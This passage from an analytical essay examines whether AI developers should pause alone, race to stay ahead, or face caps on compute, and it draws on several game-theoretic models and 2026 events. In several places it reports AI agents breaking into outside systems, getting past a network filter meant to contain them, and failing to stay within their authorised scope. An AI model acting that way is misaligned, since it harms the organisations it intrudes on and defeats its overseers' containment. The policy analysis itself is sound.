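People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others did not follow. METR, which evaluates AI models, had recommended such an escape clause in 2023. The clause would let a developer carry on if its rivals' scaling was too dangerous, but the developer would have to say openly that its own scaling was no longer safe. Outside readers often thought the promise was firmer. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast.

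Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026 it added to its page on the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and the July version of the policy states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover. Neither statement commits Anthropic to pausing, so a rival can't plan around it.

### The pauses of 2026

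In February, Anthropic described a lone pause as a situation that had not yet arisen, but it arose within months. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Both developers then stopped some of their work.

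| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, disclosed on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks for the training, apparently now over |
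| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Announced by September 25, no end reported by October 7 |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported on September 28, still shelved on October 7 |

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's August measures, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether its September pause covers training without tools, though the press read it as a halt to training the latest models. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributes the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.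 OpenAI says it will resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Rivals kept releasing models. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Google presented a new frontier model days after OpenAI's September announcement (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Meta delayed a model, but Mark Zuckerberg attributed the delay to Meta's own safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

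These events are weak evidence of how rivals respond to restraint. A model released in August comes from work done months earlier, and developers don't publish how much compute they spend on research each week. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only on August 18, so rivals had little chance to react to it. OpenAI and Anthropic were each repairing their own controls after separate accidents, so the overlap between their pauses does not show that one copied the other. OpenAI's pause was also so short that it may have barely set the company back against its rivals. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after it lifted its last August restriction.

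### How much one developer can achieve

Without direct evidence, the case for one developer slowing down alone depends on how much risky work is expected to shift to its rivals. Even if none does, the developer removes only its own part of the danger and gives up its lead.

Gan calculates the effect for three identical developers that start at a research share of 50 percent and a catastrophe probability of 75 percent. One commits to a lower share, and the other two then choose the share that suits them best.

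| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The top row uses the share that a common rule would set. If one developer adopts that share alone, the catastrophe probability falls by 18 points, compared with 69 points if every developer adopts it. Most of the 18 points come from that developer's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, Gan's hazard formula would give a probability of about 61 percent, so their slowdown accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points.

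The gain is small partly because of how separate dangers combine. At full speed, each of the three developers contributes a third of the cumulative hazard. Removing one developer's share would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 60 percent, removing a second would lower it to 37 percent, and removing the third would bring it to zero. The first developer to stop reduces the probability least because another developer may well cause a catastrophe anyway.

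Rivals slow down in this example because the restrained developer has nearly dropped out of the contest. Each of the other two now wins the prize about half the time, up from a third, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a further improvement in its odds adds proportionally less to its expected winnings. But they also have a reason to speed up, because a month's head start shifts the odds more when they are near one half than near one third.

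Gan finds that when one developer makes a small cut, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of each developer's other business, where N is the number of developers. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is also the baseline value, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut. With four it is 8. One developer's restraint could therefore make rivals slow down or speed up, depending on the value of the prize, which nobody has measured.

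Even a hostile response would not cancel the benefit in this model. If one developer cut its research share to 0.06 percent and both rivals raised theirs to the maximum of 95 percent, the probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to about 68 percent. Anthropic's warning that a lone pause could make the world less safe therefore depends on something that is not in Gan's model, where all developers are equally careful. If the one that pauses is more careful than the others, its absence could add risk that the table does not capture, for instance because its safety research would have helped everybody. Anthropic believes that it is more careful, but this belief also suits its commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence.

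### Who pays for it

A developer that slows down alone ends up worse off, and its rivals get much of the benefit. Under Gan's formulas, a developer that cuts its research share to 0.06 percent finishes the takeoff period about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, even after counting its better chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while each rival's more than doubles.

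A developer gives up much less with a milder cut. If it goes down to 5 percent, it finishes about 14 months behind its rivals but loses less than 5 percent of its expected payoff, because the lower risk makes up for most of its lower chance of winning. This still reduces the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, more than half of what a lone developer can achieve. But Gan counts only what a developer is worth at the end. A real developer more than a year behind might lose customers, staff and investors long before then, and might never finish.

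### Why other models are more hopeful

According to UChicago Harris, a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one developer can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's example, by contrast, the developer that shows the most restraint loses.

Part of the difference comes from what each model assumes a developer does when it slows down. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a developer under less pressure to hurry can spend more on safety. Gan holds safety effort fixed, and whatever a developer takes away from research goes to serving customers. Slowing down then brings no extra safety work, which probably makes restraint look less useful than it would be.

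The commitment result also depends heavily on rivals believing that the developer will stay slow even when speeding up would benefit it. A company that can rewrite its own policy has trouble convincing them of this, and Anthropic's rewrite has probably made any company's pledge harder to believe. A short pause to repair security controls is not this kind of commitment, because everyone expects it to end.

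Fudenberg and Koh also find that the leader can improve safety by pausing alone, but for a different reason. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader stops until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level, but the leader's pause still helps because only the most capable developer adds to the danger. For the same reason, a follower that pauses alone does nothing for safety.

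The disagreement is therefore largely about where the danger comes from. Gan assigns a share of it to every developer, whether ahead or behind, so one developer's pause can remove only its own share. That fits accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents caused and no other developer could have prevented by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits a danger that appears only at the highest level of capability yet reached, and it fits only while the leader is well ahead. If several developers were close together and the leader paused, another would soon take the lead.

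Unlike Gan's, the developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, so a follower that catches up has a reason to start pacing too. This works less well when developers keep their best models to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a developer can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. A leader that paused under those conditions could find out too late that a rival had overtaken it.

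### Spending a lead on safety

A developer can also wait until late in development to slow down. It moves fast until its models approach a dangerous level, then stops and uses its lead for safety work while rivals catch up. Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay when it is ahead follows this plan. Stopping late lets researchers study the models that pose the danger, and rivals need time to take advantage of the pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions.

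The lead has to be long enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a rate g while a racing developer advances at a rate of 1. A leader that is a distance D above the safety threshold must wait for a time D/g before safety catches up. A rival that is a distance G behind draws level after a time G. The lead therefore covers the whole wait only if

G ≥ D/g

Suppose that safety progresses half as fast as capability (g = 0.5). A leader three months of full-speed research above the threshold needs a six-month lead to wait for safety to catch up. If its lead is only four months, the rival arrives with two months of waiting left. A leader that stopped at the threshold would be better placed, because it could continue at half speed without adding danger. A six-month lead would then last twelve months, since the rival would gain only half a month on it each month.

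Safety work may take far longer than a lead of several months. Karnofsky thinks that protecting Anthropic's models from state-backed hackers would have meant pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He also says the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capability thresholds within two years. If he is right, a lead of several months would be too short to put that protection in place, though it could be long enough for smaller jobs, such as fixing a known flaw or testing a model more thoroughly before using it to build the next one.

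The timing of a pause also matters, because dangerous models stay in use during it. Gan's equations imply the following rough figures, although Gan does not report them. For a single developer without rivals, a one-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.09 if it comes a quarter of the way along the capability index, and by about 0.05 if it comes halfway. Past about 0.6 on the index, the pause raises the hazard, because a month of exposure to the existing model adds more hazard than a month of safety research removes. At full speed, the developer reaches 0.6 with two months of the takeoff period left. If it moved all its idle research compute into safety work, it would learn roughly twice as fast, and the cutoff would move to about 0.7.

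These figures may understate the value of a late pause. In the baseline, Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, but much of the case for pausing late is that stronger models would help with the research. A developer could also take its most dangerous model out of use during the pause. Even so, the calculation is evidence against continuing until the danger is obvious and only then stopping.

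The plan also depends on the developer knowing that it leads. Anthropic requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, which will be hard to get if competitors keep their strongest models internal. Its commitment ends when it loses the lead, even if the safety work is unfinished. That condition is sensible for a developer that thinks a careless rival would be worse, but it means the commitment restrains the developer least when competitors are close.

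### What a lone pause can still do

A pause can be worthwhile even if no rival notices. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and an agent in a later training run had got past a filter meant to contain it. Stopping that work removed a danger OpenAI itself was creating, regardless of what Google or xAI did next. Anthropic's argument about the weakest developer setting the pace has little force in such cases, because a rival's recklessness does not make a developer's own uncontained agents safer.

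A pause might also inform people outside the company. A developer gives up revenue when it stops, so stopping is more persuasive than another warning. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause to "sound the alarm" could some day be the best option, but he doubts that it would work now. A developer can be unable to show that a model is safe and still be far from showing that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

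That objection is weaker when the danger is already visible. An intrusion into another company's systems leaves records that outsiders can check, so they do not have to trust the developer's estimate of a future risk. OpenAI's pauses may therefore carry more information than a pause over an ambiguous biology test would have. It is too early to tell whether the pauses changed anybody's mind.

A promise to pause can have effects before anyone pauses. Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because staff across the company knew that releases depended on it. That target was within reach, but he says the goals for the next level of safeguards were so daunting that Anthropic had to choose between long shots and ordinary gradual improvement. The threat of a pause seems to motivate people best when they can still do something to avoid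 it.

The old policy also set a precedent. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in claiming the credit, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticises the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that it deserves it. The practice that spread was writing down risks and safeguards, and Anthropic does not claim that any rival slowed its research because of the pledge.

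## Speeding up a more cautious developer

A developer that fears powerful AI can slow down or try to stay ahead of developers that fear it less. The case for staying ahead is that if somebody will build powerful AI anyway, it is better for the most careful developer to build it first. This is second-best reasoning because it takes the race as given and concerns only who should win it.

### Anthropic's reasons for joining the race

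Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. In *Two Anthropics*, the blogger Dubach (2026) splits their thesis into two parts. The first is that powerful AI was coming whether or not safety-minded developers were at the frontier, so they had to be there. The second is that, once there, they would compete on safety and push their rivals to become safer too, in a "race to the top".

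Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a narrower reason: safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods behave as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them could prove it.

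These are reasons to stay near the frontier, and a developer a few months behind the leader could probably do most of the same research. A later Anthropic text, which kouteiheika quotes in a sceptical Hacker News comment, goes further and describes the company as making "a calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should hold the frontier instead of ceding it to less careful ones.

In 2023, Anthropic said it did not want to speed up dangerous technology but feared that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated models. It generally did not publish its capability research then. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, then released it once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed.

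### When a head start lowers the risk

Suppose that two developers compete and that only the first to arrive can cause a catastrophe. The cautious one arrives first with probability p and then causes a catastrophe with probability a. Its rival, if it wins, causes one with the higher probability b. The total catastrophe probability is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

Now somebody supports the cautious developer and raises p by Δ. If both developers hurry more as a result, and this adds ε to each one's risk, the total changes by

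ε − Δ(b − a)

Support lowers the total only if Δ(b − a), the shift in the odds times the difference in safety, is larger than ε, the risk that the faster race adds. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Case | Cautious developer arrives first | Its risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 50% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Support, nothing else changes | 60% | 20% | 40% | 28% |
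| Support adds 2 points to each risk | 60% | 22% | 42% | 30% |
| Support adds 3 points to each risk | 60% | 23% | 43% | 31% |

Raising the more cautious developer's chance of winning by ten percentage points would be a considerable achievement, but it would lower the total risk by only two points, because it would change the winner in one case out of ten and lower the risk by 20 points in that case.

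The added risk could easily be that large. In Gan's baseline, the value of a month implies that the probability of catastrophe rises by about two percentage points if all three developers finish the takeoff period one month sooner. The comparison is loose because Gan starts from a much higher probability, 75 percent.

The formula also assumes that the danger ends once one developer wins. If each developer can cause a catastrophe whether it wins or loses, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 percent, no matter which developer is more likely to win. A head start would then help only if the winner used it to stop its rival or to protect everyone from the rival's models.

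### How much developers differ in safety

Independent assessors do find differences between developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published safety grades for nine of them. Anthropic came first with a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. *AI Companies Absorbed in Development as Safety Slips Back* (Min, 2026), in the Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*, lists a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

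The value of a head start therefore depends on which rival the cautious developer displaces. On these grades, Anthropic scores far above xAI and DeepSeek but only slightly above OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the rival's risk in the example were 25 percent instead of 40, the same ten-point shift in the odds would lower the overall risk by only half a percentage point, and a very slight acceleration would cancel that benefit.

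The grades are also a rough measure. Seven experts worked from public data and from what the companies told them. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so a low grade for any of them may partly reflect missing information. The experts judged policies and practices, and nobody knows how to convert those judgments into a probability of catastrophe. They also failed all nine companies on existential safety, so even the company with the best grade may pose a high risk.

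Two of the three best-graded developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had models break into outside systems this year. The incidents show that neither could reliably contain its models, but they aren't enough to rank the two without knowing how many comparable tests each developer ran. A developer that searches its records and discloses what it finds will also look worse than one that never searches. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

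Competition might even lead cautious and reckless developers to behave alike. Polborn (2025) models a dangerous contest between players who value the prize differently. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. If AI development works like this, outsiders can't predict much about how a developer will behave in a close race from its concern about safety.

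### What happens to the rival

Supporting one developer can weaken another. When chips are scarce, a careful developer's purchases leave fewer for its rival, and a researcher who changes employers weakens the old one. Anthropic, however, began as an additional competitor. People who leave a developer because they care about safety may also leave it less careful. Suppose a lone developer's risk is 30 percent with them and 40 percent without them. If they leave and start a developer with a risk of 20 percent and an even chance of winning, total risk is still 30 percent, so any extra hurry makes the move harmful.

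If a careful developer takes the lead, a rival could also agree to stop competing with it. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so another developer could hardly count on that promise when deciding how fast to go.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled support as cheaper compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. Writing Xₚ for the first amount and Xₛ for the second, the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

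Xₛ^α / Xₚ^(θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. With the illustrative values α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, a developer that doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.71. If its risk of disaster was 20 percent (four-to-one odds of avoiding one), the risk rises to about 26 percent. To double its performance compute and keep the risk at 20 percent, it would have to quadruple its safety compute.

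Jensen and colleagues then computed what competing developers would choose at different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because that developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A small subsidy often does harm, unless safety is easy to combine with performance.

The result also depends on how much more careful the favoured developer is, which the three researchers measure by how costly it believes safety to be. Subsidising a much more careful developer is typically better for safety than subsidising its competitors, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often lowers safety overall. If the Future of Life Institute's grades are any guide, Anthropic is only somewhat more careful than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Subsidising Anthropic could therefore lower safety, but this isn't a firm prediction,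 because the model leaves out developers entering or quitting the race and a letter grade is a poor substitute for a belief about costs.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has a similar pattern, because the leader takes more precautions the longer its lead. If the careful developer is 0.2 behind and the enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Pushing the careful developer forward by 0.1 halves the leader's lead and raises the risk to 80 percent. The risk falls below 60 percent only if the push exceeds 0.4, which puts the careful developer more than 0.2 in front. A funder who can only bring the careful developer level with its rival should therefore not speed it up, at least in this model, where a developer's own attitude to safety plays no part.

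Rivals may also become less careful once another developer overtakes them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices, and raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. This is a reason to help a careful developer that has fallen behind, since it might otherwise neglect safety, but it also suggests that the developer it passes would become less safe. A game with individual players is weak evidence about companies, though *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues, about strategy in general, that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

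### When safety findings spread

A careful developer can lower the risk without winning if its rivals copy its safety methods. Suppose the rival in the example copies enough to bring its risk down from 40 to 30 percent. In an even race, total risk falls from 30 to 25 percent, compared with the two-point reduction from the ten-point shift in the odds. But the gap in risk between the two developers is now smaller, so the same shift would lower total risk by only one more point. The two halves of Anthropic's thesis therefore work against each other, because a successful race to the top makes it less important which developer arrives first.

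The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own. Dubach objects that shared regulatory pressure could explain this just as well. The laws that require such frameworks came later, which somewhat favours the race-to-the-top explanation, although developers may have anticipated them. Adopting a similar document also does not make a developer's models equally safe.

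Lower standards can also spread from one company to another. Min reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or abandoning their "red lines", the levels of danger at which they had said they would stop. The institute fears this will pressure other companies to lower their standards.

Safety methods may also speed up the developers that copy them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to Anthropic, people have long disagreed about whether developing this method was really safety research, because it makes models more commercially valuable as well as better behaved. Anthropic thinks it was, because later safety work built on it. But a rival that adopts such a method may gain customers and money for its next model along with the safety.

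### Whether a careful developer stays careful

Support arrives before anyone can see what the developer will do with it. In the example, the benefit of a 60 percent chance of winning disappears if the cautious developer's risk later rises from 20 percent to a little over 23 percent. A funder can't easily prevent this by paying only for safety research, because the same chips can run both safety and capabilities research.

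Anthropic's record is mixed. It withdrew its pledge to pause, and NDTV reports that it is among several companies that once banned military uses of their technology and have "gradually reversed course". However, according to Dubach, Anthropic refused to relax its remaining restrictions on military use, and a government contracting dispute and a court fight followed. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model was good at exposing weaknesses in computer systems. Military policy is at best indirect evidence about catastrophe risk, but it shows that some of the company's limits have held when they were expensive.

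Dubach expects safety to keep constraining Anthropic's business, but warns that the company's commercial scale increasingly puts its mission in conflict with revenue and customers. Supporting Anthropic would increase that conflict. A developer close to winning has more to gain from another shortcut than a developer with little chance, unless its owners or the law stop it from taking the shortcut.

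### A public project that puts safety first

A government could enter the race with a project committed to safety over speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare "in some environments". UChicago Harris says such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private developers to be more cautious. It adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model, but does not name a project.

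The entry of a safer public project could persuade a private developer to stay out of a race. In the earlier AGI example, where a catastrophe costs everyone 200, the developer joined the race because winning was worth −20 and staying out −80. Suppose its only rival is instead a public project with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Staying out is now worth −10 and an even race −15, so the developer does better to stay out. In this example, that holds only if the project's risk is below 10 percent.

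The effect is weaker if other private developers keep going. With a second private developer already in the race and equal chances for everyone, the first gets about −37 by joining and −45 by staying out, so it still joins. On these numbers, public entry works best when the public project becomes the main competitor, or when private developers expect each other to stand aside as well. The project would also have to stay careful under political pressure to win. If it drew its chips and researchers from a fixed supply, it could cause the shift from safety to speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find when more developers share the same resources.

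### The case for slowing everyone instead

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, challenges the premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. People often delay or abandon valuable technologies over safety or ethical concerns. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. In many of these cases, countries reached similar policies without a treaty.

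She also doubts that a careful winner helps if nobody knows how to make the technology safe. In the formula, a and b would then both be high and almost equal, so changing the winner would achieve almost nothing. Racing would also leave everyone less time to find a solution.

One of Grace's models shows that even a careful developer facing a reckless one might do better to give up the race. Each side divides its effort between safety and capability. The reckless side puts everything into capability, and the careful side would lose its 50 percent chance of winning if it put everything into safety. In the model, an unaligned AGI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and the reckless side has somewhat worse plans for the future if it wins. However, half of the careful side's safety work carries over to its opponent, so by working only on safety it can bring the opponent halfway to full safety.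 In the model, that gain in safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

The result depends on how much of the safety work carries over to the opponent. If none did, giving up would let the reckless side win with no precautions, and racing would be better. Grace uses the example to argue that the right choice is sensitive to assumptions like this one, and that people who favour racing have mostly not checked them. She doesn't present the example as a forecast.

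Anthropic would reply that safety work requires frontier models, so a developer that gave up the race would soon have less to share. Others argue that a campaign to slow AI would mostly restrain careful developers, since they are the ones who listen, and leave reckless ones ahead. A third reply is that a limited delay should be saved until late in development. Grace finds this plausible but unsettled. She is more sceptical that having people with good values build AI helps much, though she says she would still "pay a lot to be in the room".

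Nick Beckstead, a funder of work on global risks whom Grace quotes, made a different case for speed in 2015. He wrote that faster progress could reduce total exposure to extreme risks, because advanced AI might help with the other risks. That argument favours speed by any developer that can build the technology safely, so it still matters how much developers differ in that ability.

Anthropic accepted part of Grace's argument in 2023. It wrote that if safety turns out to be unsolvable, very advanced AI must not be developed, and that its own role would be to provide the evidence and raise the alarm. It also warned that the signs might appear suddenly and be hard to spot. The remaining disagreement is partly about how likely safety is to be unsolvable, and partly about whether a company whose business depends on continuing to develop AI would recognise this in time.

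Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI developers would be enough for a decent slowdown. Several of them publicly supported a slower pace in September 2026, which makes it harder to treat the race as fixed, though no binding limit has followed. People deciding whether to speed up a careful developer should therefore compare that with using the same money and influence to slow all developers. In the example, lowering both developers' risk by three points would do more good than shifting the odds by ten points.

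## Changing how many developers there are and how much compute they have

A government can influence the race without choosing a winner. It can change the number of developers, for instance by allowing or blocking mergers, and how much compute they have, through caps, taxes and subsidies. Either change can lower the risk in one industry and raise it in another.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

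Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers moves effort from safety to speed. Without rivals, a developer's only reason to spend on speed is to reach AGI sooner. Competition adds another reason, because each unit a developer moves from safety to speed also raises its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. All the developers make the same shift, so their odds stay even, but less of the pool goes to safety.

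An example with invented numbers is simpler than their model but has the same pattern. Each of N identical developers has R units of resources and puts a share a into speed and the rest into safety. AGI arrives at a random date, and one unit spent on speed would bring it in a year on average. The developer that gets there first causes a catastrophe with probability a, so spending a fifth of its resources on speed means a 20 percent risk. As in the earlier AGI example, a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and a catastrophe costs everyone 200. Developers discount the future at 10 percent a year. When none of them can gain by changing its share, a satisfies

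(4N − 1)a² − (N − 1 − 6q)a − q = 0, where q = 0.1/R

The table gives the solution, which is also the catastrophe probability once AGI arrives.

| Developers | 1 unit divided among all | 0.2 units each | 1 unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 18.3% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 19.1% | 20.5% |

Dividing one unit among five developers instead of leaving it with a single developer raises the risk from 10.8 to 19.1 percent. More than half of that increase comes from going from one developer to two. On these numbers, a merger that took the industry from five developers to four would reduce the risk very little.

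### When each developer brings its own compute

In Gan's model, adding a developer makes every developer race harder, even though the newcomer brings its own chips and takes none from the others. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, and an extra developer raises both terms. The first term rises because each developer accounts for a smaller part of the industry's danger, so it ignores more of the harm its own speed causes. The second rises because each developer has one more rival to take the prize from. The newcomer's own business lowers π, the prize's share of industry value, but (N − 1)π still rises.

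| Developers | Least hazard reduction for a month's delay | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth developer changes nothing, because the other four already put all the compute they can into research.

Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers, so four developers with a 50 percent research share are together as dangerous as two. This assumption isolates the effect on incentives, but it probably understates the danger of adding a developer, because another set of frontier models creates another chance of an accident.

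Gan therefore also tries a fixed hazard per developer, which changes the effect on research shares. Beyond three developers, each one races less hard, because the prize makes up less of what it can expect to own, while a catastrophe would still destroy its business. Gan's formulas imply a research share of about 34 percent with five developers, down from 50 percent with three. Total risk still rises, from 75 to about 87 percent, because more developers could cause a catastrophe. An official who watched only the research shares would see developers slowing down as the danger grew. Gan finds that total risk rises with each developer added, from one up to five, but does not prove that it always does.

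These figures apply when a developer disappears along with its compute, which is not what happens in most mergers. If two of Gan's developers merged and kept all their chips, the new company would have twice the compute of either one and could advance about 1.4 times as fast at the same research share.

There is little direct evidence on how the number of competitors affects real developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That supports the idea that competition can discourage caution, but a government can't infer from it whether three developers would behave better than five.

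### The critical market size

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every developer more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources make AGI's arrival safer if the market is below the critical size, and more dangerous if it is above that size, where developers race at a loss.

In the example, a developer's expected payoff at the moment AGI arrives, before anyone knows who has won, is

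100(1 − a)/N − 200a

When each developer has one unit of resources, this is about 12 for two developers and −8 for three, so the critical size lies between two and three. Raising each developer's resources from 0.2 units to 1 lowers the risk from 16.0 to 15.1 percent with two developers but raises it from 17.3 to 17.8 percent with three.

The reversal happens because developers care when AGI arrives. If they expect to gain from it, they have a reason to hurry even without rivals, because they want the gains soon. With more resources, they will get the gains soon anyway, so they can put more effort into safety. If they expect AGI to hurt them, they go slowly partly to postpone it. But with plentiful resources, going slowly postpones it only briefly, so they have less reason to do so.

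A cap or tax on compute can therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. If a government cut each of two developers from one unit of compute to 0.2, the risk once AGI arrives would rise by about a percentage point. With five developers, the same cut would lower the risk by more than a point.

However, with two developers, the cut also delays the average arrival of AGI from about 3 years away to about 16. The probability of a catastrophe within ten years then falls from about 14 percent to 8 percent, even though AGI is slightly more dangerous when it comes. Whether the cap has backfired depends on what people do with the extra years. The example leaves out safety research done outside the developers, and if there were much of it, the cap could lower the risk on both measures.

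Nobody has measured the critical size for the real industry. It depends on how much developers expect to win, how much they fear a catastrophe and how many of them are close enough to the frontier to count. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) also models rivals that race at a loss. Tan concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability this would take. If Tan is right, a cap on compute would slow the race without removing the reason for it.

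### What a higher price for compute does

In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of dearer compute depends on the technology. If a developer multiplies both its safety compute and its performance compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

With identical developers, a higher price for compute makes everyone safer if θ is greater than α/β and less safe if it is smaller. Here θ is the difficulty of keeping more capable systems safe, and α and β are the returns on safety and performance compute. When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. A tax on compute would therefore help in the earlier example, where θ was 2. At θ = 0.5 a tax would do harm, because doubling all compute improves the odds of safety by about 19 percent.

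No one has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which training for helpful answers and training for harmless ones scaled similarly with model size. That is mildly encouraging, but a developer may not be able to control a model that gives harmless answers.

Jensen and colleagues also consider developers that differ in how well they turn compute into performance, which matters for governments that want to help smaller challengers. When safety is easy to combine with performance, cheap compute for the weaker developer can make everyone safer, because that developer no longer has to neglect safety to keep up. When the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, the same subsidy narrows the gap between the developers and leads both to put less effort into safety. Supporting the stronger developer is then safer, and if the trade-off is steep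 enough, it is safest to support neither. These are patterns found by computing the outcome for many chosen values, and they haven't been proven to hold generally.

### Fewer developers with more support

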